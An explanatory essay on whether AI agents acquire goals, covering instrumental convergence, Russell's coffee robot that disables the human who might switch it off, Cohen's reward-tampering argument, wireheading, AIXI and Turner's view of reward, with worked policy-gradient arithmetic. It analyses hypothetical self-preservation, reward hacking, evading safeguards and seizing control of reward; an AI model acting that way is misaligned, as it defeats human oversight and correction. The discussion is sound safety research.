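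Suppose the settlement needs a machine to make oxygen, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant that isn't available. The planner has to generate ideas, and the judge has to rate the promising ones highly, even though it has no concept of a lubricant. It can do this by working backwards. At first it gives a high rating only to the finished settlement. When the planner predicts that an oxygen machine will lead to a settlement, the judge stores a high rating for whatever pattern of activity in the planner represents "oxygen machine". Later it does the same for the gear and then for the lubricant. In model-free learning, value spreads backwards in a similar way, from dropping a cup into the bin to gripping the cup.

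This can go wrong in two ways. The first is *outer misalignment*, where the judge's rule doesn't match what the designers want. If the rule counts airtight shelters, the robots might cover the plain with shelters too small for anyone to live in. A more capable machine can do more damage with a bad rule. A machine that runs a company and whose only goal is a high share price might learn to hack into the stock exchange and change the price.

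The second is *inner misalignment*, in which the judge's stored ratings don't match the ratings it would give if it saw the actual results. The robots may have learned to value oxygen machines so highly that they keep building them when the settlement has plenty of air but nowhere to sleep. Hawkins describes such a split in people. His book has a section on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, and he approves of doing so. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he regrets how hard it is for people to separate their rational side from their evolutionary heritage. But if a learned model can overrule the system that gave it its motives, a machine's planner might do the same to the judge that its designers wrote.

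Hawkins also expects engineers to build in safety features, such as a car's ability to brake for an obstacle when the driver doesn't. The comparison is weak, because the car never tries to get around its own brakes. Suppose engineers add a module that stops a robot from copying its own software. The module may work well until the robot has a reason to copy itself, but then a robot much more intelligent than the module will look for a way past it. It would be safer if the robot wanted to leave the module alone, but the engineers would have to work out how to give it that motive.

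### The robot that fetches coffee

A machine may also acquire a motive that is not in the judge. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that a few subgoals, such as staying switched on and gathering resources, help with almost any final goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell defended it against LeCun and Zador in a 2019 public exchange, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

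Russell described a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is a chance, however small, that a human will switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the best policy is to press the button. The robot needs no survival instinct or desire for power to do this, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off.

Some arithmetic shows what this depends on. Suppose that fetching the coffee takes *n* steps, that at each step the human switches the robot off with probability *p*, and that pressing the button takes one extra step. Without the button, the robot succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it presses the button first it always succeeds, but the delay multiplies its return by the discount factor γ. So pressing is better when

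$$\gamma > (1-p)^n$$

With ten steps and a 1% risk at each, the right-hand side is about 0.904, so a robot with γ at 0.99 presses the button and one with γ at 0.9 doesn't. Russell's claim that any risk, however small, is enough holds if pressing the button has no downside for the robot. The designers could therefore prevent the robot from pressing it by making the robot care about the human, and LeCun's main reply was that of course they would.

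LeCun gave five answers:

- The robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.
- Only very stupid designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
- Competent designers would also include a way to add new safeguards later.
- Even a superintelligent machine is physically vulnerable.
- A second machine built solely to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

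Zador added that attacking people is risky, since they may retaliate, and is only one of many solutions. He compared it to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not the natural choice.

Russell replied that switching off the human was the best solution to the problem he had defined, and that changing the problem didn't refute this. To show that competent people do choose bad objectives, he pointed to Facebook. LeCun had said that the company stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell asked why it would have stopped if the objective had been right. LeCun saw the same history as evidence that people can fix an objective when problems appear.

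LeCun's first answer works for a single cup of coffee, but not for a robot that has to keep a floor clean indefinitely. His last two are about stopping a dangerous machine, not about where its motives come from. The second and third are the strongest, but in them LeCun concedes the point that matters for Hawkins's argument. If designers have to add safeguards to stop the robot from protecting itself, then self-protection can arise without designers deliberately adding that motive.

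LeCun also said that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much less strongly than built-in ones, because otherwise solitary animals like orangutans would seek dominance too. That may be true of animals, which don't plan far ahead, but a good planner will pursue a subgoal exactly as hard as its final goal requires.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, suggested during the exchange that the two sides mainly disagreed about how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador might accept a 99.9% chance of giving machines the right values, while Russell wouldn't when humanity's survival was at stake.

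### From protecting a goal to seizing power

A robot might guard its off switch without trying to take over the world. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one. The weakest is that some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents will pursue these things. The strongest is that they will pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

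Thorstad accepts the first claim but thinks the main arguments fail to establish the third. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Drexler accepts instrumental convergence for systems that act on final goals, and thinks many people wrongly extend it to any sufficiently intelligent system.

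Thorstad pays particular attention to a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can settle permanently into any of five conditions, each with a different reward, and one of them is being switched off. If we shuffle the rewards in every possible way, being switched off will have the highest reward in one-fifth of cases. In the other four-fifths, a sufficiently patient agent will do better by staying on. More generally, most ways of shuffling the rewards favour actions that keep more options open.

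To test this reasoning, Thorstad adds "Dreamland", a large set of harmless conditions, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If there are 95 of these and five other conditions, the best one is in Dreamland in 95% of the shuffles. If agents behaved this way, we could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent would see that all the ways of counting sheep are much the same, then counting conditions isn't a good guide to what agents will do. Thorstad also points out that rewards in training aren't assigned at random. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, but a longer list of possible crimes doesn't make a crime more likely.

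This is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't affect Russell's robot. Russell specified the reward and then worked out what the robot would do, with no shuffling.

Thorstad is less convincing on whether training will give machines acceptable values. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it gave sensible moral reasons for refusing. This shows that the model understands morality, which makes it less likely to misread an instruction. But if Hawkins is right that a model of the world has no motives, understanding morality isn't enough to make a machine act morally. GPT-4o's training may also have given it better motives, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence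 of that.

### Machines that only predict

One response is to build a system that models the world but doesn't judge which outcomes are better. Bengio has since proposed something like this, called Scientist AI. One part would come up with theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions and report how uncertain its answers are. Neither would choose actions to bring about an outcome. People could consult the system in their research or ask it how likely another AI system's plan is to cause harm.

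In the 2019 debate, LeCun said that autonomous machines will need objectives, and that these should be partly trainable so that the people in charge can teach the machine to behave. He expects this to be much easier than controlling people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while laws and education can influence people's objectives only from outside.

LeCun's approach suits a planner with a separate component for its objective. A language model has no such component to edit, and whatever goals it has are spread across its weights. The trainable part of LeCun's design also brings back the problem with the judge. Bengio pointed out in reply that networks trained to evaluate other networks tend to be biased. A network that learns to satisfy a fixed evaluator may end up producing the same output every time because that output scores well.

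It is less clear whether a system trained only to predict would develop goals. Unlike the coffee robot, it gains nothing during training by influencing what happens. But this difference may disappear once people act on its predictions, because some predictions can then cause the events they describe, as when a forecast of a bank run starts one. Selection by accuracy alone favours a prediction that came true because it was published as much as one that was well founded. A predictor could also learn goal-directed behaviour from the human writing it trains on.

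People can easily turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would lead to some result, carrying out that action and telling it what happened. The predictor may have no goals, but the whole system steers towards the result and may have reason to avoid being switched off. Many people will want to build such systems because they want robots that build things as well as machines that answer questions.

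A pure predictor also may not become intelligent enough to be worth building. Prediction is good training for easy questions, whose answers just come to mind. Solving a hard problem requires breaking it into parts, trying an approach and dropping it when it isn't working. These are choices about what to think next, and one view in AI safety research is that a system can learn to make them well only if it is somehow rewarded for thoughts that turn out to be useful. On this view, leaving out this reward would make the machine less intelligent as well as less dangerous.

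Companies train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which fits this view but doesn't prove that prediction alone could never have produced the same skills. So the most capable systems in use are not pure predictors. Their developers added reward to make them think better, whether or not they meant to give them motives.

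## The argument that an agent trained on reward comes to want reward

There are two separate arguments that developers who add reward to make a model think better may also give it aims they did not plan. The first is that maximising a single reward is enough to produce most of the abilities we call intelligence, along with many subordinate aims. The second is that a capable agent will aim at the reward signal itself and try to take control of whatever delivers it. The arguments are easy to confuse because the agent is called a "reward maximiser" in both, but one can accept either and reject the other. For example, a robot rewarded for cleanliness might learn a hundred skills without ever considering where the reward comes from.

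### One reward, many abilities

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton hypothesized in their 2021 paper *Reward is enough* that we can understand every ability that makes up an agent's intelligence as a means of getting it more reward.

*Reward is Enough*, a set of McGill University course slides, reproduces the argument's two main examples. A squirrel acts to keep its hunger low, so it has to recognise good nuts, collect them, choose where to hide them, remember the places, and bluff other squirrels about where they are. A kitchen robot is rewarded for cleanliness, as judged by a person who occasionally inspects the kitchen, so it has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, predict mess from what people say, and encourage young children to make less of it. Nobody needs to give the robot separate goals for memory or language, because both help it earn its reward.

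Sutton defended the hypothesis in AIhub's interview *What is AI?* (2021). He pointed to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. In chess, every reward is zero until the game ends, yet the program learned to value things like the safety of its king because it learned a value function, which predicts the final result from the current position. Sutton thinks people's goals work in much the same way, and that wanting money, a car or a house is part of getting reward. If he is right, designers who write one reward function also create many subordinate goals that they never wrote down.

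The TechTalks article *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the paper's hypothesis circular because Silver and his co-authors define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then conclude that maximising reward produces intelligence. The article compares this reasoning to the explanation given by a doctor in Molière's play, that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Sutton comes close to conceding the point when he says that a general ability to maximise reward makes a system intelligent "almost by definition". He responds that the paper describes the problem an intelligent system has to solve and leaves the method open. That is reasonable, but a description of the problem can't be used to predict what a particular learning algorithm will produce.

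The same article argues that reward can only select from what a learner already does. For example, a mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat. Before AlphaZero began learning, people gave it the rules of the game, a way to represent the board and a procedure for searching through moves.

Some parts of an intelligent system may work worse if they are trained on reward. *Reward Is Not Enough*, a reply to the paper, imagines redesigning a man's brain so that every part of it changes to make bad experiences less likely. He goes camping, hears something scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a spider running towards him. Afterwards he is less keen on camping, as intended, but he is also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling and less likely to recognise a spider when he sees one. A capable learner therefore needs to train its perception on accuracy.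 *Reward Is Not Enough* describes the hypothesis as trivial if "reward" means reproductive success over many generations, and mostly false if it means the signal that trains an animal during its life.

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues agree that a single reward number could produce some abilities, such as imitation. But they think social intelligence involves trading off several objectives that one number represents poorly.

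Glukhov's *Reward is not enough* (2022) makes the most useful criticism for the question of where goals come from. It points out that the kitchen robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. A reward for cleanliness therefore doesn't determine the robot's subordinate aims, since persuading children to be tidy and getting rid of them would both earn it. The reward depends on an inspection, so the robot could also earn it by fooling the inspector. The criticism doesn't refute the claim about intelligence, because a robot that could destroy every source of mess would have plenty of abilities.

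### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would interfere with its reward even if its designers measured exactly what they cared about. In their example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, and software reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent has to learn how its actions affect the number.

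Two hypotheses explain all its past rewards. One is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the other is that it equals the number the camera sees. Nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, so the two numbers have always matched. Bayes' rule gives the effect of this record on the agent's beliefs:

$$\frac{P(\text{camera}\mid\text{history})}{P(\text{box}\mid\text{history})}=\frac{P(\text{history}\mid\text{camera})}{P(\text{history}\mid\text{box})}\times\frac{P(\text{camera})}{P(\text{box})}$$

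Both hypotheses predict the history equally well, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds do not change, however long the agent continues its ordinary work. To learn which hypothesis is correct, the agent has to make the two numbers differ, for instance by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It then receives a reward of 1, because the number is read through the camera. This is evidence against the box hypothesis, and it gives the agent a reason to leave the paper in place.

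The designers could try to teach the agent that such tricks don't count. Michael Cohen considers this in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose the designers press a button whenever a reward is false, and the agent ignores rewards that arrive while the button is down. The agent can then adopt a slightly longer hypothesis, that the reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Cohen thinks enough measures of this kind might make the camera hypothesis too complicated for the agent to give much weight to, and he would like someone to find out.

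### Six assumptions

In the interview, Cohen goes through the assumptions that lead from the box to a catastrophe:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands the value of finding out which hypothesis is correct.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis.
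4. Experiments cost it little.
5. Its possible actions are varied enough that some plan would give it secure control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

The second, third and fourth assumptions depend on one another, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose honest work keeps the number on the box at 0.6, while the paper would show the camera a 1. The agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of *q* and cares about the next *N* steps. If the camera hypothesis is true, the trick gains it 0.4 at every step. If the box hypothesis is true, the agent wastes one step and loses 0.6. So the test is worth running when

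$$0.4\,qN > 0.6\,(1-q)$$

If *q* is 1%, the agent should run the test if it cares about at least 149 steps, and if *q* is one in a billion, it should do so if it cares about at least 1.5 billion or so. An agent that cares about only five steps should run the test only if *q* is above 23%. Cohen therefore thinks that a *myopic* agent, one that cares only about the near future, could be safe. The calculation leaves out the risk that people notice the paper and switch the agent off. The reward lost by being switched off also grows with *N*, so an agent with a long horizon needs an experiment that nobody will notice or mind.

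Cohen thinks the third assumption fails for a program that plays chess. "I get a reward for winning" is a very simple hypothesis. The rival hypothesis has to include a planet, a computer on that planet and some way of interfering with the computer, and the program can test it only by making chess moves. An agent that does economically useful work in the physical world has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity for it.

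The last two assumptions explain why the agent would go further than using a piece of paper, which somebody would take away. To get the highest possible reward for as long as possible, it has to prevent people from intervening. After that, it can still make its reward a little safer, for example by building defences against comets. The agent would protect its camera with the same energy that people need to grow food. Cohen doesn't expect other reward-seeking AI systems to stop it, because it could offer them control of their own rewards and they would have no reason to refuse.

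He also expects less advanced agents to behave, since an agent that can't win a conflict gains nothing by starting one. That seems too simple, because it assumes the agent judges its chances correctly. An agent that overestimates them might try to tamper and fail.

### An agent defined by its appetite for reward

Marcus Hutter, one of Cohen's co-authors, had already defined an ideal agent of this kind. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, combines a theory of prediction with a theory of decision to get AIXI, an agent that no real computer could run. At step *k*, it chooses the action

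$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right, where each *q* is a computer program that might describe the world. A universal computer *U* runs *q* on the agent's actions and outputs the agent's observations *o* and rewards *r*. AIXI considers every program that matches its experience so far and weights each one by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program that is three bits longer counts one-eighth as much. Hutter (2012) explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that this follows Epicurus in keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence and Ockham in favouring the simple ones.

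The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the last step, *m*. AIXI works backwards from that step, averaging over the possible outcomes of each action and assuming that AIXI will always choose the best action. It then takes the first action of the best plan.

The box and camera hypotheses are both programs of this sort. If the camera program is three bits longer, AIXI starts with odds of eight to one against it, which is easily close enough to make a test worthwhile. If the rival hypothesis is a thousand bits longer, as it might be for a chess program, AIXI will in practice never test it.

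AIXI is optimal in a limited sense. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent can expect more reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, though another agent may do better in a particular one. The weights also depend on the choice of universal computer, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a bad choice can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally. For example, AIXI may expect disaster from every action it hasn't tried, and so never try any of them. Even an ideal reward maximiser, then, isn't always willing to experiment, though adding deliberate exploration helps. Cohen has used this reluctance to design a pessimistic agent. For each plan, it assumes that the worst of the plausible hypotheses is true, which deters it from doing anything very new.

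AIXI wants reward by definition, because maximising reward is the only goal in its formula. Its designers' intentions aren't part of the formula. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that AIXI would "arguably" seek power whatever rewards its creators gave it. The paper also works out how to replace the sum of rewards with other measures of value, so a powerful ideal planner doesn't have to be built around reward.

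### Agents that can change what they see

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau examined tampering in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They gave AIXI-like agents a "delusion box", a device that can change an agent's inputs before they reach it. An agent that maximises reward will set the device to deliver the highest reward all the time. An agent whose goal is to observe a certain outcome can fake the observation, and one that wants to predict its inputs correctly can make them trivially predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment has a reason to leave the device alone, since it learns nothing from inputs it has faked. Ring and Orseau also argued that once the reward maximiser has the device, it cares only about surviving and keeping its own code intact.

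Researchers call this behaviour *wireheading*, after rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through a wire. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) separates it from specification gaming because the remedies differ. Designers can fix specification gaming by writing a better measure, but to prevent wireheading they need a system that can't control its own reward. A better measure isn't enough, because the agent can gain by covering the camera even when the magic box's number is exactly right.

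An ideal planner doesn't always have this incentive. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that the power to modify itself is harmless to a planner that judges possible futures by its *current* utility function, the rule it now uses to score outcomes. The danger arises for a planner that counts whatever rewards it will receive after the change. Suppose the trash robot considers dangling a cup on a string in front of its camera. The plan scores well if the robot adds up the 1s that the camera will send, but it scores 0 if the robot applies its present rule to the predicted scene, because no trash has gone into the bin.

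Designers could therefore avoid wireheading by building the safer type of planner, but it would need a rule it can apply to a predicted scene. Such a rule is fairly easy to write for trash in a bin. Cohen says he has seen no convincing way to turn an instruction like "make the world better" into a program that selects actions. If the planner has to learn the rule from rewards, it again has to work out whether the rewards depend on the box or the camera.

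These results have very different standing:

| Claim | What it is about | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIXI has the highest expected reward, averaged over its weighted environments | An ideal planner | Theorem |
| A record in which box and camera agree cannot separate the two hypotheses | Any agent that follows Bayes' rule | Theorem |
| A planner that judges futures by its current utility function can safely have the power to modify itself | An ideal planner | Theorem |
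| Advanced agents will test their reward and seize control of it | Future AI systems | Forecast that depends on six assumptions |
| Training on reward produces a network that plans to maximise reward | Trained networks | Forecast |

### Does a trained network fit the description?

The case for running the test with the paper depends on the agent already ranking its plans by expected reward. Suppose training has instead produced a robot that ranks plans by how much trash ends up in the bin. Even if it understands that its reward comes through a camera, it has nothing to gain from the experiment, because neither result would change what it wants to do. The argument therefore shows what a sufficiently capable agent that wants reward would do, but not that training produces such an agent. Alex Turner disputes that training does this, arguing that reward strengthens the computations that lead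 to it without becoming the goal of those computations.

One of Cohen's two replies is that an agent often has to find out during a task what counts as success. He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must watch the score and work out what raises it. He says "reward" is just our name for any observation the agent treats as evidence about its goal, and an agent that depends on an observation may be able to interfere with it.

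Training can produce agents that use reward like this. Suppose a simple network learns to choose the left of two levers because it gives a reward of 1 and the right one gives 0. If we freeze the network's weights and swap the rewards, it will keep choosing left. But suppose we train a network with a memory, show it its recent rewards and swap the levers from time to time. It can learn to switch after a few failures, and will still do so after we freeze its weights. The second network has learned to treat reward as information, so Cohen's first assumption is plausible for agents that see their rewards while they work, though less plausible for agents that don't. Cohen replies that an agent that can't see any reward once deployed will be of limited value in some settings.

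Treating something as evidence isn't the same as wanting it, though. A nurse relies on a thermometer to check whether a patient's fever has gone, but she doesn't want to run it under the cold tap to lower the reading. Cohen could say that the nurse has an enormous bias towards the hypothesis that her job is about the patient. To him, "it wants to win at chess" and "it is convinced that reward comes only from winning at chess" mean the same thing. On his terms, the dispute is then about his third assumption, and whether training gives a general-purpose system the nurse's bias. A pretrained language model already has a concept of a patient's health before it gets any reward, which might help it acquire that bias, but it also has a concept of a grader, which might not help.

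Cohen uses "reward" broadly. In his example, an assistant that tries to hear "perfect, that's great" from its user is a reward maximiser, even if its developers trained it on a completely different score. This broad definition makes the theory easier to defend, but designers can no longer use the theory to predict which observation their system will end up pursuing.

His other reply is that a system is unlikely to earn far more reward than any person could unless it is trying to maximise reward. He allows exceptions for narrow tasks like chess, and it isn't obvious that general ability is different. A system could excel at a wide range of tasks by caring about doing each one well. It would earn less than a perfect reward maximiser only where it could tamper with the reward and tampering earned more reward than doing the task.

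Cohen expects better training to close that gap. People are a natural counterexample, because natural selection favoured having descendants, yet few people try to have as many as they can. He answers that evolution is slow and hasn't had time to adapt us to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could test a policy in situations that haven't happened yet and correct it whenever it missed some reward. This could work, but a policy would learn to tamper only if the imagined situations included successful tampering and the algorithm fully rewarded it. Developers who noticed the tampering would presumably penalise it. The worry is more serious where developers can't tell tampering from good work.

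*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) restates the conclusion more confidently. It cites the 2022 paper for the claim that an agent's optimal strategy for maximising reward is, if feasible, to preserve itself and tamper with its reward. It also cites that paper as theoretical evidence that sufficiently advanced agents are likely to be misaligned. The first claim is sound as long as it includes "if feasible". The second needs the further premise that advanced agents will be maximising reward.

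Bengio and colleagues give a reason to doubt that premise when they also warn of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal from training. Such a system may have no interest in its reward signal, so we can infer little about what it will do from the optimal strategy for maximising reward. Reward tampering and goal misgeneralisation are both real possibilities, but evidence that a system's goal has drifted away from its reward makes it less likely that the system will tamper for the sake of reward. A developer who wants to guard against both has to find out which kind of system training has produced.

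## The argument that reward shapes motives without becoming their object

Alex Turner thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce a system that mainly wants reward. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes an assumption Cohen's argument needs, that a trained agent ranks its plans by expected reward. Turner argues that a reward function determines how the learner changes after each action, and does not measure how good different outcomes are.

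Turner makes the first claim fairly precise by defining a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. The trash robot would be one if, whenever it had the choice, it pressed a button that sent it reward and left the floor dirty. Turner expects capable agents to have some weaker interest in reward, so an agent that occasionally pressed the button wouldn't refute him.

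His example is going out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in your brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby. If you had been thinking about how the pizza would activate your reward circuitry, credit assignment would strengthen that thought too, and you might gradually become someone who seeks reward for its own sake. But most people in a pizza shop are thinking about pizza and their friends, so credit assignment strengthens those thoughts instead.

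### Deriving the update

Turner is mainly concerned with *policy gradient* methods, the family of algorithms that developers commonly use to train language models on reward. Suppose each episode is a single choice. The policy takes action *a* with probability π(*a*), which depends on the network's weights θ, and the action earns a reward R(*a*). The expected reward is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,R(a)$$

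The algorithm has to find the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest, which mathematicians write as ∇J. The rewards don't depend on the weights, so only the probabilities change:

$$\nabla J=\sum_a R(a)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(a)$$

This sum includes every action, even those the robot has never tried, so the algorithm can't compute it from experience. But ∇π equals π∇log π, by the rule for differentiating a logarithm, and substituting this gives an average over the actions that the robot actually takes:

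$$\nabla J=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)\big]$$

So the algorithm can let the robot act, record the reward, and move the weights a little in the direction R(*a*)∇log π(*a*). A positive reward makes the action more likely, and a bigger reward makes the change bigger. In a longer episode, the simplest version of the method multiplies each decision's change by the total reward, so it strengthens useful and useless steps alike.

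Reward appears in this formula only as a multiplier, so the robot doesn't need to detect it. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because readers would be much less tempted to assume that a robot must want its cognition-updater.

The algorithm still pushes the weights towards higher expected reward. In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo recommends asking separately what the algorithm optimises and what the policy optimises. He dislikes the essay's title because it suggests that there is only one target.

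### A button worth ten pieces of trash

Suppose the trash robot can either put a piece of trash in the bin, for a reward of 1, or press its reward button, for a reward of 10. It presses the button with probability 0.0009. The policy keeps a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to *e* raised to the score. For a policy of this kind, Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) derives a simple rule for how the exact gradient changes the score of action *i*:

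$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i}=\pi_i\,(R_i-J)$$

The change in an action's score is the action's probability times its *advantage*, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. The average here is 0.9991 × 1 + 0.0009 × 10 = 1.0081. So the exact gradient raises the button's score by 0.0009 × (10 − 1.0081), or about 0.0081, and lowers the bin's score by the same amount.

The robot, however, learns from samples. This is how a single episode changes the button's score, before the algorithm multiplies the change by its step size:

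| Episode | Probability | Change to the button's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Puts trash in the bin | 0.9991 | −0.0009 |
| Presses the button | 0.0009 | +9.991 |
| Average | | +0.0081 |

The positive average comes entirely from an event that happens about once in 1,100 episodes. With a fixed policy, the probability of no press in 1,000 episodes is 0.9991 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.41. In such a run, every update slightly strengthens putting trash in the bin and weakens pressing the button. Many algorithms subtract the average reward first, so a run of identical rewards changes nothing. But if the robot sometimes wandered off and earned 0, these algorithms would also strengthen putting trash in the bin.

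With a step size of 0.1, a single press raises the probability of pressing from 0.09% to about 0.66%, so the next press probably comes much sooner. Two robots with the same reward function and starting weights could therefore end up with different habits because one of them happened to bump into the button.

Turner's first claim therefore depends on what the agent explores. If the probability of a press is 0.0009 per episode, the robot will almost certainly press the button at least once in 10,000 episodes. If it had to unlock a cabinet and rewire a circuit to get the same reward, the probability might be one in a billion, and the robot would almost certainly not succeed even in a million episodes. Turner advises keeping the button away from an agent until it can foresee what pressing it would do.

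Geodesic simulated a similar choice. A model can solve 80% of its tasks honestly, while a hack that earns the reward without completing the task always works. If the model starts equally likely to try either, the exact gradient leads it to the hack. If the hack starts rare enough, the model first learns to solve the tasks honestly but switches to the hack as training continues. In this simulation, the exact gradient always reaches the highest reward in the end. When Geodesic used small samples instead, runs with the same starting point ended in different places, and some starting points that were safe under the exact gradient sometimes led to the hack. So sampling can keep an agent away from the button or lead it there early.

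### Can training reinforce something the agent has never tried?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, describes how an agent might come to want reward without first pressing a reward button by chance. In his example, the agent receives its reward as one of its inputs. A curious agent notices this input, works out that its behaviour affects it, and wonders whether to try to increase it. At first the agent decides not to, but a slightly different agent that decided to try would receive more reward, so training pushes the agent towards trying.

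Quintin Pope, who helped Turner develop the argument, replied that the algorithm isn't that sophisticated. If the agent never answers yes, it is never rewarded for doing so, and nothing strengthens that answer. Oliver Sourbut, another participant in the discussion, added that a neural network can still become more likely to do something it hasn't tried, because changes to its weights also affect similar behaviour. A robot rewarded for pressing lift buttons on the way to the bin might become more likely to press buttons in general. Sourbut also pointed out that half the purpose of reinforcement learning algorithms is to explore enough.

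Wei Dai's story seems possible, but it requires either some variation in the agent's answer or a helpful generalisation from other tasks. A large network trained on many tasks will probably have plenty of both, so the claim that an untried action can't be reinforced offers less protection than it would for a robot with two separate scores.

### Why the convergence theorems do not settle the matter

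Some theorems show that a reinforcement learning algorithm will eventually find the policy with the highest expected reward. If these theorems applied to real agents, and pressing a button earned the most reward, every agent would end up pressing it.

Turner illustrates this with *value iteration*, an algorithm that keeps a table of how good each state is and repeatedly passes value back to the states that lead there. If taking a drug on the other side of the world would be extremely rewarding, that value spreads back from state to state until it reaches your current one, and the best policy is to travel there. People don't behave like this, partly because they have never tried the drug. Value iteration is given a model of where every action leads, whereas algorithms that learn by trial and error have to discover this, and the usual proofs that they converge assume they keep trying every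 action in every state.

No agent in the physical world can meet this condition. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain learns, points out that perfect exploration includes dropping an anvil on your own head. Turner concludes that the theorems don't apply "even in spirit".

That goes too far for software. A coding agent can crash its computer in training and restart immediately from a fresh copy, so it can explore much more than an animal or a robot can. The theorems still don't guarantee that it will find every way to get reward, but it is likely to find the easy ones. An agent might also learn to seek reward without trying everything first, so failing to meet a theorem's conditions doesn't prove that its conclusion is false.

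### Selecting for reward also selects for what comes with it

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, raised the most important objection in the discussion. Developers use gradient descent to find policies that earn a lot of reward. An agent that understands the world well will usually earn more by choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task. So Christiano expects that, over time, training will select agents that seek reward.

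Turner had partly anticipated this. When reward always comes with something else, as it did with the white paper cups, selecting for reward selects equally strongly for that other thing. An agent that wants reward then has no advantage over one that wants white things, so we can't infer from the selection that we will get the agent that wants reward.

Christiano replied that this works only if reward and task completion match perfectly in practice, which he considers an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, added that the condition might roughly hold if the only way to get undeserved reward were to seize complete control of the reward process. It is much less likely to hold when people rate the agent's work, because the agent can almost always earn slightly more by working out what the raters will like than by doing the task well. The agent can find these small gains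 in ordinary episodes.

Byrnes defended a weaker version of Turner's position, arguing that early in training an agent may come to like completing the task, getting reward or both, and that it is hard to predict which. Higher reward favours reward-seeking if all else is equal, but a training method may also favour simple policies or ones close to the starting point. If the agent came to like the task first, it might later protect that preference.

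Christiano's objection seems right where a grader makes predictable mistakes. But it doesn't follow that an agent trained by that grader would want the number that the learning algorithm receives. The agent could learn to care about what its raters will approve of, and it might have no interest in a button that raised the number without affecting their opinion.

### The comparison with evolution

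Turner also argues that "training selects for reward" does not imply "the trained agent wants reward", because the same inference would give a false conclusion about humans. Natural selection favours *inclusive fitness*, roughly success in passing on one's genes through one's own offspring and those of relatives, yet most people want food, friends, sex and status, and many use contraception. Cohen tried to explain away this same counterexample.

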